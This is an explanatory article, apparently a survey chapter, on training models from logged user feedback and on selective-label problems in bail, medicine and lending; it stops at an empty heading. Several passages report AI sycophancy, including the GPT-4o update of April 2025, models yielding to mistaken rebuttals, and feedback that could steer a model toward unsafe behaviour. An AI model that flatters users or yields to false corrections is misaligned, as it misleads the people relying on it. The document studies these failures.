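| --- | --- | --- | --- |
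| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Difficult maths and coding requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge questions | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but they come from raw text, without ratings or a separate reward model. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on the maths and coding requests. When it instead learned to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Those answers came from older models, and many had disappointed the users.

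A follow-up unrelated to the answer produces almost no training signal. If the user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities hardly change.

The log-ratio measures how the model responds to an objection, and the objection may be wrong. Models often give in too easily. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kim and Khashabi in which a rebuttal swayed models more when it came as a follow-up in conversation. Casual remarks also swayed them more than formal criticism, even when the remarks gave no justification. If a user insists on a false date and the model would accept it, self-distillation trains the model to give that date from the start. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot tell well-meant feedback from attempts to steer a model toward unsafe behaviour.

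A valid request may not be a good lesson for every future conversation. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each follow-up into parts. Correcting a factual error or a missed length limit changes the model's default behaviour. A request for an analogy from cooking trains a second component, which decides after each answer whether a similar refinement would help. An unrelated request for a poem leads to no update.

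With simulated feedback, this raised the average score of Qwen3-8B on a set of varied tasks from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for ordinary self-distillation. With real feedback, the gains were smaller on a test that used real users' requests. The win rate of Ministral3, a 14-billion-parameter model, over the logged answers rose by about one percentage point. Lower-quality feedback may be part of the reason. Li, Pan and colleagues found that 97.0% of the simulated users' first responses were relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with only 50.4% of the real users'. Tests with simulated users may therefore make this kind of learning look easier than it is.

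### Silence and selection bias

Most users never explain what they think of an answer, so developers may want to learn from simpler signs, such as whether the user copied it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two statistical problems with this kind of data.

Many people read a useful answer without copying it, so the lack of a reaction doesn't mean the answer was bad. Some answers are also more likely than others to draw a reaction. People often copy a fact they have looked up but seldom copy a friendly chat, even one they enjoyed. This is a form of selection bias, in which the cases that show up in the data differ systematically from those that don't. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as bad would learn to score facts above conversation.

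Wang, Yang and colleagues write the data as

$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the user copied the answer, $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked it, and $T$ is 1 if this was an occasion on which the user would copy an answer they liked. Only a copied answer reveals both hidden values. An uncopied one may belong to a satisfied user who doesn't copy, a dissatisfied user who would have copied something better, or a dissatisfied user who wouldn't have copied anything.

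Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate $p$, the probability that the user liked the answer, and another to estimate $q$, the probability that the user would copy an answer they liked. The second of these is a propensity. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the probability that a silent user was satisfied is

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

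Suppose 70% of users like a factual answer and 70% like a friendly chat, but the propensity, the chance that a user who likes a response copies it, is 80% for the answer and 10% for the chat. A user who doesn't copy the response then has a 32% chance of having liked it if it was the factual answer, and a 68% chance if it was the chat. ImplicitRM would count the uncopied chat as 0.68 of a good example and 0.32 of a bad one. It then updates both networks, recalculates these shares and repeats.

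To test this, Wang, Yang and colleagues took three datasets in which the true ratings were known and hid many of them to imitate copying. They measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model could explain:

| Dataset | Silence counted as negative | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
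| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

Accounting for silence clearly helps, although existing methods already provide most of the improvement. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure fell to 68% when ImplicitRM did not account for silent but satisfied users, and to 65% when it did not estimate propensities.

The correction is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the estimated probabilities are right, and a log of copies isn't enough to confirm that they are. If people copy an answer 20% of the time, it could be that 80% like it and a quarter of those copy it, or that 25% like it and 80% of those copy it. Distinguishing the two cases requires more data, which could come from asking a random sample of users what they thought.

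The correction also accounts for differences between answers but not between people, because the networks' only inputs are the request and the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues say that 1% to 3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and that these users often have extreme opinions. Propensity weighting, which gives extra weight to cases that were unlikely to be recorded, could reduce this bias if the log contained enough information about who reacts.

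### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had more feedback than almost anyone, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. It normally tested many small changes to training separately, combined them in one new model and evaluated that model before release.

The flattering GPT-4o update combined the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

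OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and completed the release on April 25. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It then withdrew the update, which took about 24 hours.

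The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the training. If people click thumbs-up when a model flatters them, a more flattering model scores better in both.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that a model can become sycophantic after training on clicks and still pass a large company's tests, but much weaker evidence that the clicks were the cause, since they were only one of several changes. The company calls its explanation an "early assessment". It doesn't report training the same model without the clicks, say how much weight they had or describe the primary signal. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on "short-term feedback", but it also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a usual part of training, so it is unclear how much this update differed from earlier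 ones.

Other research makes the suspected cause plausible. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarises an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) concludes that training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic if agreeable answers are overrepresented among those with a high reward. Suppose a model goes along with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, but in 40% of its highest-scoring ones. Training that favours the highest-scoring answers will raise the overall rate.

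Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. In feedback that users had submitted, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. A developer who rewarded every thumbs-up would have encouraged the risky behaviour, although the ratings don't show that this behaviour was what pleased people.

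### What model judges miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, show what a developer might lose by ignoring users and letting a strong language model judge the answers. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by deleting the condition that stops a database command from erasing every user. They also collected 1,000 real complaints. A larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a smaller one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each answer, once with the feedback and once without.

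Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, and asked another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. The last column shows how often it chose the revision with the fix.

| Test | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
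| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every test. Even telling the models only that something was wrong raised the larger model's success rate by 3.4 points and the smaller model's by about 10. The judge often chose the unfixed answer or called a tie, apparently because it favoured changes in style over changes in content. Models also seem to have trouble recognising fixes they could not have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on problems it could solve without help and 72.2% on those it could solve only with feedback.

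The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints because the researchers knew what was wrong, and human reviewers mostly agreed with the automated check of whether a revision had fixed it (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For real complaints, the kappa was only 0.24 and some users may have been mistaken, so the 34% figure could be quite inaccurate. The study also used the feedback only to revise answers, not to train a model.

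If the finding holds in training, it affects much of the work on learning from chats. RLHI discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original, so it may lose some corrections that only a user could have supplied. Model judges also produced most of the test scores for RLHI, DRIFT and self-distillation, so those scores could fail to reflect real corrections and overstate the value of a more polished style.

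Hong and colleagues found a related weakness when they asked 26 models to predict whether users had reacted well or badly to an answer. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, identified 89.1% of the good reactions but only 61.5% of the bad ones. A model trained on user feedback identified fewer of the good reactions (82.1%) but more of the bad ones (72.4%). User reactions evidently contain information that general-purpose models haven't fully learned, though a model that predicts displeasure well may still be unable to judge whether the answer was true.

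### When a user can judge and when an expert is needed

Whether a user is a good judge depends on the question:

| Question | Who can answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Did the answer follow my instructions? | The user |
| Is the tone right for an email to my manager? | The user |
| Does the code run on my computer? | The user, after trying it |
| Is this dose safe with my other medicine? | A doctor or pharmacist |
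| Is my theory about my neighbours true? | Somebody with independent evidence |
| Should the model answer everyone this way? | A reviewer who considers other users too |

Many users ask about topics they don't know well, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* notes that answers from widely used models usually contain no errors that would be obvious to them. Professional developers who use a coding assistant are an exception, because they are experts as well as users.

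Users' reactions can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues describe people who had Claude draft personal messages, sent them, and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A rating given when the draft appeared would not have captured that regret.

The last question in the table comes up often. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter real complaints for those that should apply to everyone who asks the same thing, and only 47.9% passed. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that is a good reason to change their recipe but not everyone else's.

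Experts have limits too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the revised answers too long and too varied in subject for people to compare reliably. A specific complaint can make an expert's task much smaller. If a user writes that the dose in the second paragraph doesn't match the leaflet, a pharmacist can start by checking that dose.

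## Outcomes recorded for only some decisions

No expert can look up whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan. Courts, hospitals and child protection services also have records that lack outcomes for some people, which is called the selective labels problem. A model trained on such records can be badly wrong about those people.

### What the records estimate

Let $X$ be everything the log records about a case before the decision, $T$ the decision and $Y$ the outcome. $T=1$ means that somebody made the choice that reveals the outcome, such as ordering a test, granting a loan or releasing a defendant. The log contains $Y$ only where $T=1$, so a model trained on it estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, T=1)$. People usually want $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the risk for everyone who looks like this in the records. This equation connects the two:

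$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X) = P(Y{=}1 \mid X, T{=}1)\,P(T{=}1 \mid X) + P(Y{=}1 \mid X, T{=}0)\,P(T{=}0 \mid X)$$

The log provides every term on the right except $P(Y=1 \mid X, T=0)$, the risk among the cases without a recorded outcome.

Suppose 1,000 patients look alike in a hospital's records, and 100 of them have a certain disease. Doctors test 200 of the patients, guided by a sign they notice but don't write down, such as how ill the patient looks. The tests find 60 cases. The other 40 are among the 800 untested patients, whose risk is 5%.

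| What the trainer does with the untested patients | Estimated risk |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves them out | 60 of 200, or 30% |
| Counts them as healthy | 60 of 1,000, or 6% |
| Knows the truth about them | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |

The 30% estimate would be right for a patient whom a doctor has already decided to test, but it is six times too high for the patients doctors would not test. The hospital needs accurate estimates for this second group if it wants the model to find missed cases. Ordinary validation on data from the same log won't reveal the error, because those patients were all tested too, and 30% of them are ill.

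The log gives the right answer if two conditions hold. First, among cases with the same $X$, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome. If the doctors had picked 200 patients at random, they would have found about 20 cases, or 10%. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of $T=1$, a condition called overlap or positivity. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers about an algorithm's performance under these conditions, but only a range when the decision-maker sees information missing from the log. For the 1,000 patients, the range runs from 6%, if none of the untested patients is ill, to 86%, if all of them are. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

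Recording the sign would help with the first condition but might not satisfy the second. If the doctors tested everyone with the sign and nobody else, the log would still contain no outcomes for patients without the sign.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

In the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The records show whether released defendants came back to court, but not whether the detained ones would have. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used bail records to compare an algorithm with judges without guessing what the detained defendants would have done. Their method, contraction, needs judges who receive similar cases, more or less at random, and who differ in how many people they release. It works like this:

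1. Take the cases of the most lenient judge, since the log has outcomes for most of them.
2. Have the algorithm rank the defendants whom that judge released, from the riskiest to the safest.
3. Detain the riskiest on paper until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
4. Count the failures among those who remain released, divide by all of the lenient judge's cases, and compare the result with the stricter judge's failure rate.

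For example, the lenient judge might release 900 of 1,000 defendants, 90 of whom miss their court date, while a stricter judge releases 700 of 1,000, 63 of whom miss theirs. To match the stricter judge's release rate, the algorithm has to detain another 200 of the lenient judge's 900. If those 200 include 45 of the 90 who missed their date, the remaining 45 are 4.5% of all cases, compared with the stricter judge's 6.3%. Detaining 200 at random would leave about 70, or 7%, which is worse than the stricter judge's rate.

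Every outcome in this calculation comes from the log, because the algorithm only detains people a judge released and never releases anyone a judge detained. Random assignment also keeps the judges' unrecorded reasons from biasing the comparison, since both judges should see about the same mix of nervous, remorseful and hostile defendants.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that Lakkaraju and colleagues used this method to show that algorithms can beat some judges at reducing reoffending. This is better evidence for using an algorithm alongside a judge than for replacing the judge. In the example, the algorithm chooses among the people who remain after the lenient judge has detained 100, perhaps because of something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. A court that let the algorithm handle all the cases would lose the judge's screening.

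Contraction also can't assess a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge did, and its results are noisy if that judge handled few cases. Its results would be misleading if clerks sent the most serious cases to the strictest judges. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes another complication, money bail. A judge often sets a sum, and a defendant who can't raise it may stay in jail. Detention then depends partly on wealth, and defendants who pay have a financial reason to return to court. Two judges who set different sums could have different failure rates even if they released the same people.

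Later work uses differences between judges for training as well as testing. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* treats the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, one that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that refines the older heuristics and applies the result to a real criminal justice case.

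### Treating expert agreement as a label

Contraction depends on judges who disagree. When they all agree to detain a certain kind of defendant, the log may contain no outcomes for that group. For example, New Hampshire can refuse bail to anyone arrested for murder, so its records would contain little information about how such defendants behave after release, and a model could only extrapolate from defendants who are different.

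De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using the agreement itself. They first train a model to predict the experts' decision, which the log records for everybody. If the model gives a case less than a small probability $\epsilon$ of getting $T=1$, they assume that the experts were right about it and fill in the outcome the experts expected. The training set becomes

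$$\{(x_i, y_i) : T_i = 1\} \;\cup\; \{(x_i, T_i) : P(T{=}1 \mid x_i) < \epsilon\}$$

Almost all cases in the second group have $T_i = 0$, so they enter the training set with an outcome of 0. The training set excludes cases on which experts' decisions vary, unless the log has a real outcome for them. De-Arteaga and colleagues can then reweight the data to correct the remaining imbalance, provided the experts had no important unrecorded reasons for their decisions.

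De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A call worker decides whether to investigate each report. For investigated reports, the data shows whether the child was officially placed outside the home within the next two years. The records covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children, with over 800 variables for each report. The researchers used the first report about each child and set $\epsilon$ at 5%.

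The method made almost no difference to overall accuracy on the real data. Call workers were seldom predictable enough when they screened out a report, so the method added few labels. The model trained only on investigated reports already gave low risk scores to the children whom workers confidently screened out.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then altered the data so that call workers investigated at the slightest suspicion and were always right when they didn't. The model trained only on investigated cases overestimated the risk for many children whom workers had rightly screened out. This error did not show up when the model was tested only on cases with real outcomes. The added labels fixed it. Because the researchers had built the workers' accuracy into the data, the test shows that the method can pass on correct expertise, but not that the call workers had it.

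Experts can agree and still be wrong. If all doctors believed that a disease never affects people under 30, they would test nobody under 30, and the method would record every young patient as healthy. The more firmly the doctors held this belief, the more of these labels the method would produce. De-Arteaga and colleagues left shared misconceptions and biases for future work, but they suggest comparing the model of expert decisions with the model of outcomes. If the outcome model gives a high risk to cases that experts nearly always dismiss, the model, the experts or both are wrong, and somebody should review those cases.

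The same difficulty arises with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors who expect no recovery may withdraw life support, and nobody then finds out whether the patient would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of what would have happened. This is more direct than inferring a prognosis from the decision to stop treatment, but the experts may share the beliefs that led to that decision. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) argues that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

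### Using what is known about the whole population

Some assumptions are easier to defend because they come from data outside the log. Suppose a health survey found that 10% of patients like the 1,000 above have the disease. About 100 of the 1,000 would then have it, and since the tests found 60, the other 40 or so must be among the untested.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, build this kind of knowledge into a statistical model. It gives each patient a risk score $r$, which determines both the probability of disease and, in part, the probability of a test:

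$$r = X^\top\beta + Z, \qquad P(Y{=}1) = \sigma(r), \qquad P(T{=}1) = \sigma(\alpha r + X^\top\delta)$$

Here $Z$ stands for whatever the doctor knows that isn't in the log, and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. The number $\alpha$ measures how closely testing follows risk, while $\delta$ represents other influences, such as poor access to care or a screening policy based on age.

Many combinations of these numbers would fit the same log, so Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. One fixes the overall share of people who have the disease. The other assumes that certain features affect testing only through risk. A tall woman, for example, shouldn't be more likely to get a cancer test than a short woman with the same risk, so this constraint sets the entry for height in $\delta$ to zero. In simulations, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and accurate.

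They applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over the next ten years, 51% of them had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. National statistics suggested that about 2% of all the women would develop it. This implies a rate of roughly 1% among women who didn't have a mammogram, a third of the rate among those who did.

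When the researchers left out the 2% figure, the model estimated that the risk of breast cancer rises with age and then falls, which contradicts what is known about the disease. Britain invites women for screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have mammograms often have a particular reason, and those in the tested group were unusually likely to be ill. Including the figure made the age trend more plausible. Simpler models that used only tested women, or counted untested women as healthy, had either implausible age trends or worse predictions.

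Checking the estimates for untested women is harder. Some of them returned for a follow-up visit, and among these, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest estimated risk had developed cancer, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. This is encouraging, although women who return may differ from those who don't. The model ranked women by risk only modestly well, but about as well as established breast cancer models that use much the same information.

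The method also found that women with a high genetic risk had fewer mammograms than their overall risk would justify, perhaps because their doctors didn't have the genetic results. A model trained to predict who gets tested would have copied this pattern.

Unequal testing can also make one group look healthier than another. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients have 100 cases each, but doctors find 60 cases in one group and only 30 in the other because they test its members less. Counting untested patients as healthy then gives risks of 6% and 3%. A hospital that used those figures to decide whom to test would keep testing the second group too little. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) calls this problem disparate censorship and proposes an algorithm that estimates labels for untested patients during training, much as ImplicitRM does for silent chat users. In simulated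 data and a sepsis task with real clinical data, the algorithm reduced the difference in accuracy between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk.

### Fairness measured only on accepted people

Equality of opportunity, one standard for treating two groups of loan applicants equally, requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. If a bank approves 90 of 100 such applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in the other, the gap is 60 percentage points.

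The bank can't calculate this from its loan records. It knows whether people repaid only if it approved them, and the approval rate among approved people is 100% in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that on this standard the gap among approved people is always zero, however unfair the lender is. On two other standards the gap isn't always zero, but a gap of zero doesn't guarantee that the lender is fair.

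The bank could have a model guess which rejected applicants would have repaid. The gap it then observes can still be wrong. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between two groups in the share of people able to repay, the observed difference is

$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta + r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the rejection rates of the two groups and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_0$ are the amounts by which the model overestimates repayment among their rejected members. Say the true share is 10 points lower in group 1, the bank rejects half of that group, and the model overestimates its rejected applicants by 20 points but is right about those in group 0. The observed difference is then −10 + 0.5 × 20 = 0, and the gap disappears from the bank's figures.

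Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm, SELLF, therefore limits both the observed gap and the possible error in the guesses. It uses reinforcement learning and reweights past outcomes to better represent the rejected applicants. Its training also discourages separating accepted and rejected people too sharply, since that would leave little evidence about the people it rejects.

They tested it in a simulated lending market where applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10. A score goes up by one when the borrower repays and down by one after a default. The lender starts with 1,000, gains 0.2 from a repaid loan and loses 0.8 from a default. These are the results when the standard was equality of opportunity:

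| Training method | True gap | Lender's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, which pursues only profit | 38 points | 1,625 |
| POCAR, with fairness measured on accepted people | 37 points | 1,627 |
| ELBERT, with fairness measured on accepted people | 30 points | 1,630 |
| POCAR, with access to the true gap | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |
| SELLF, always rejecting the least promising applicants | 5 points | 1,326 |

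With fairness measured on accepted people, POCAR behaved almost exactly like the method that ignored fairness. SELLF nearly closed the gap, but its profit was about 60% lower than PPO's.

SELLF's guarantee requires overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant it might reject must have had some earlier chance of acceptance. The version in the last row violates this condition because it refuses anyone whose chance of approval falls below 25%, but it still did well. A real lender's customers may be less predictable than the simulated ones. In a simulation of school admissions that used a different standard of fairness, no method got the gap below the target of 5 points, and SELLF's gap was 12 points.

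### What would have happened after rejected advice

When a doctor rejects a recommended drug, the hospital may still learn how the patient fares, but it doesn't learn how the patient would have fared on the drug. If $Y_1$ is the outcome when the doctor follows the advice and $Y_0$ is the outcome otherwise, the log can hold $Y_1$ for accepted recommendations and $Y_0$ for rejected ones, but never both for the same patient.

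Comparing outcomes between accepted and rejected advice can mislead a trainer, because the two groups of patients may differ. Suppose an assistant recommends a drug for 100 patients. Doctors accept the advice for 60, of whom 48 recover (80%), and reject it for 40, of whom 20 recover (50%). A trainer might conclude that rejecting the advice was usually a mistake. But the doctors may have rejected it for the frailest patients because the drug was too strong for them. If only 12 of those 40 would have recovered on the drug, eight more patients recovered because the doctors rejected the advice, and training on the comparison would teach the model to recommend the drug more strongly for patients like these.

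Since a log rarely records why people reject advice, adjusting for age or test results may not be enough. A randomised trial like the one in Kenya can measure the average effect of giving clinicians an assistant, since the groups with and without it are comparable, but it can't show what would have happened if a clinician had followed a particular piece of advice they ignored.

The problem is worse for some kinds of advice. If a programmer rejects a suggested function, a developer can often run it later and see whether it works. A patient who wasn't tested may also be tested the next month. But when a lender refuses a loan, there are no repayments to check.

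### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Outcomes can also mislead when doctors follow a model's advice. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns up to six hours ahead of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

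For example, suppose a ward has 1,000 patients, and 100 of them get a warning. Without treatment, 50 of the patients with a warning and 10 of the others would deteriorate. The doctors prevent 30 of those 50 cases.

| | If nobody had acted on the warnings | What the log contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings followed by deterioration | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Deteriorating patients who had a warning | 50 of 60 (83%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

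The model is equally good in both columns. If the hospital trained a new version on the log, the new version would learn that these patients have a 20% risk, which is true only while doctors keep treating them as if it were 50%. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argue that the better a model and the treatment it prompts, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. They add that refitting it may not be the best response.

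Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. Let $A$ be a warning, $D$ the outcome in the log and $D_0$ the outcome if the hospital did not have the model. If $C$ is the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the model brings about, then

$$P(D_0 \mid A) = P(D \mid A) - \frac{C}{P(A)}$$

On this ward, the model lowers the rate from 60 in 1,000 to 30 in 1,000, so $C$ is −3 percentage points. A tenth of the patients have a warning, so the corrected figure is 20% + 3%/0.1 = 50%, which is the correct value.

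In one of their simulations, the model increased the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points. Without the correction, the measured share of warnings that were right was off by about 65%, and the measured share of cases that the model caught was off by about 40%. The corrected figures stayed close to the truth. But a real hospital would have to estimate $C$, which requires knowing how much the treatment helps the patients who get it. If doctors choose patients for reasons that aren't in the log, this estimate can be wrong in the same way as the 30% in the first example. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its warnings and makes one yes-or-no prediction for each patient.

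A prediction can also come true because people act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will live at least six months, and reserves the treatment for patients with a good outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

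The table gives invented survival rates for 100 patients of each kind. It also gives the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. AUC is the probability that the model predicts a better outlook for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
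| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model seems to have improved even though twenty more patients die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps every kind of patient and doctors reserve it for those with a good outlook, the AUC can't fall. A rise in the AUC means that patients with a poor outlook are doing worse if the hospital used to treat everyone, but that patients with a good outlook are doing better if it used to treat nobody.

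A change in calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would show that something had changed, but not whether patients had benefited. The model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of these patients now survive. The sepsis warnings also lose their calibration, but they help patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment has no effect. If a hospital kept only the models whose predictions still matched the outcomes, it would therefore be keeping models that make no difference to those outcomes.

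These proofs cover a simple case where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everybody alike. More complicated cases remain open, but the examples show that accuracy after deployment isn't enough to determine whether a model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen groups of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it.

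Missing and altered outcomes can occur together, as when a bank's decision determines both whether it sees a repayment and how the applicant's finances develop. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this combination. In one of its examples, a range of models would accept the same people, all of whom have positive outcomes. The log then contains no negative outcomes, whichever of the models produced it.

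## What training loses when failed attempts are dropped

A failure can also happen in plain view and still never reach the training data. A success-only log keeps successful attempts and omits failed ones. Some trainers filter out the failures on purpose, and others lose them through ordinary data handling:

- A program discards runs that contain an error, such as a badly formed command or an answer that ran past the length limit.
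- The people who prepare a dataset keep only clean demonstrations. As Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, point out, recordings of robots failing and recovering remain scarce.
- Nobody closes an abandoned case. A customer who gives up on a chatbot and phones the company leaves a conversation without a result, and a trainer who selects finished cases never sees it.
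- A person rescues the task, and the log stores it as completed, as in the Sirius nut-assembly data.

Runs can be discarded for very different reasons. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), a study of agents that operate apps through code, discarded 4,244 runs. A judge model had rejected 41% of them as wrong or poor solutions. In another 22%, the agent used an app that the task was not supposed to need, which could be a mistake or an unforeseen solution. Most of the rest came from faults in the simulator or the model's servers, although an agent could also cause a simulator fault by making too many calls at once. If all of these runs are logged only as "invalid", a trainer can't tell the agent's mistakes from server faults.

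### Choosing between two methods

Suppose an assistant has two ways to repair broken data imports. Method A succeeds in half of 900 attempts, and method B succeeds in 80% of 100 attempts.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Share of the success-only log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | 450 | 85% |
| B | 100 | 80 | 15% |

A model that imitates the success-only log will pick A about 85% of the time, although B is much better. A trainer can't calculate either option's success rate from that log. If it also included the failures, the trainer could see that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 80%, and switch to B.

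Imitation does still move in the right direction, since the assistant used B only 10% of the time before. If $\pi(a)$ is the share of cases in which the model uses method $a$, $q(a)$ is the method's success rate and $\bar q$ is the average success rate (here 53%), then the new share is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) = \pi(a)\,\frac{q(a)}{\bar q}$$

If the trainer repeats the process, collecting fresh data with each new model, the odds of B against A grow by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 per round. They start at 1 to 9, reach 0.73 to 1 after four rounds and exceed 1 to 1 after the fifth. The average success rate rises from 53% to 54.5% after one round and 66% after five.

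Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation of successes can't lower performance. It may also hardly change the policy at all. For a single choice like this one, the relative improvement equals

$$\frac{\bar q_{\text{new}} - \bar q}{\bar q} = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\bar q^{\,2}}$$

where the variance is over the methods the model tries. In the example it is 0.0081/0.2809, or 2.9%. If the model always uses the same method, the variance is zero and it learns nothing about which method to use. A trainer can speed things up by counting only the best results as successes, but Russo warns that this may pull training away from the real goal.

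All of this assumes that the successes in the log are real. Suppose instead that a share $f$ of A's failures are logged as successes, while B's results are logged correctly. A's recorded success rate is then 0.5 + 0.5$f$, which exceeds B's 80% if $f$ is above 60%. If $f$ is 80%, the log holds 810 entries for A and 80 for B. The model's use of B falls from 10% to 9% in the first round and keeps falling in later rounds.

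Success-only logs also contain few examples of difficult tasks. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at easy tasks with a 90% success rate and 1,000 attempts at hard tasks with a 10% success rate, nine-tenths of the log will come from the easy tasks. Tasks that the model never solves supply no data, however many rounds the trainer runs.

### Driving data in which nobody crashes

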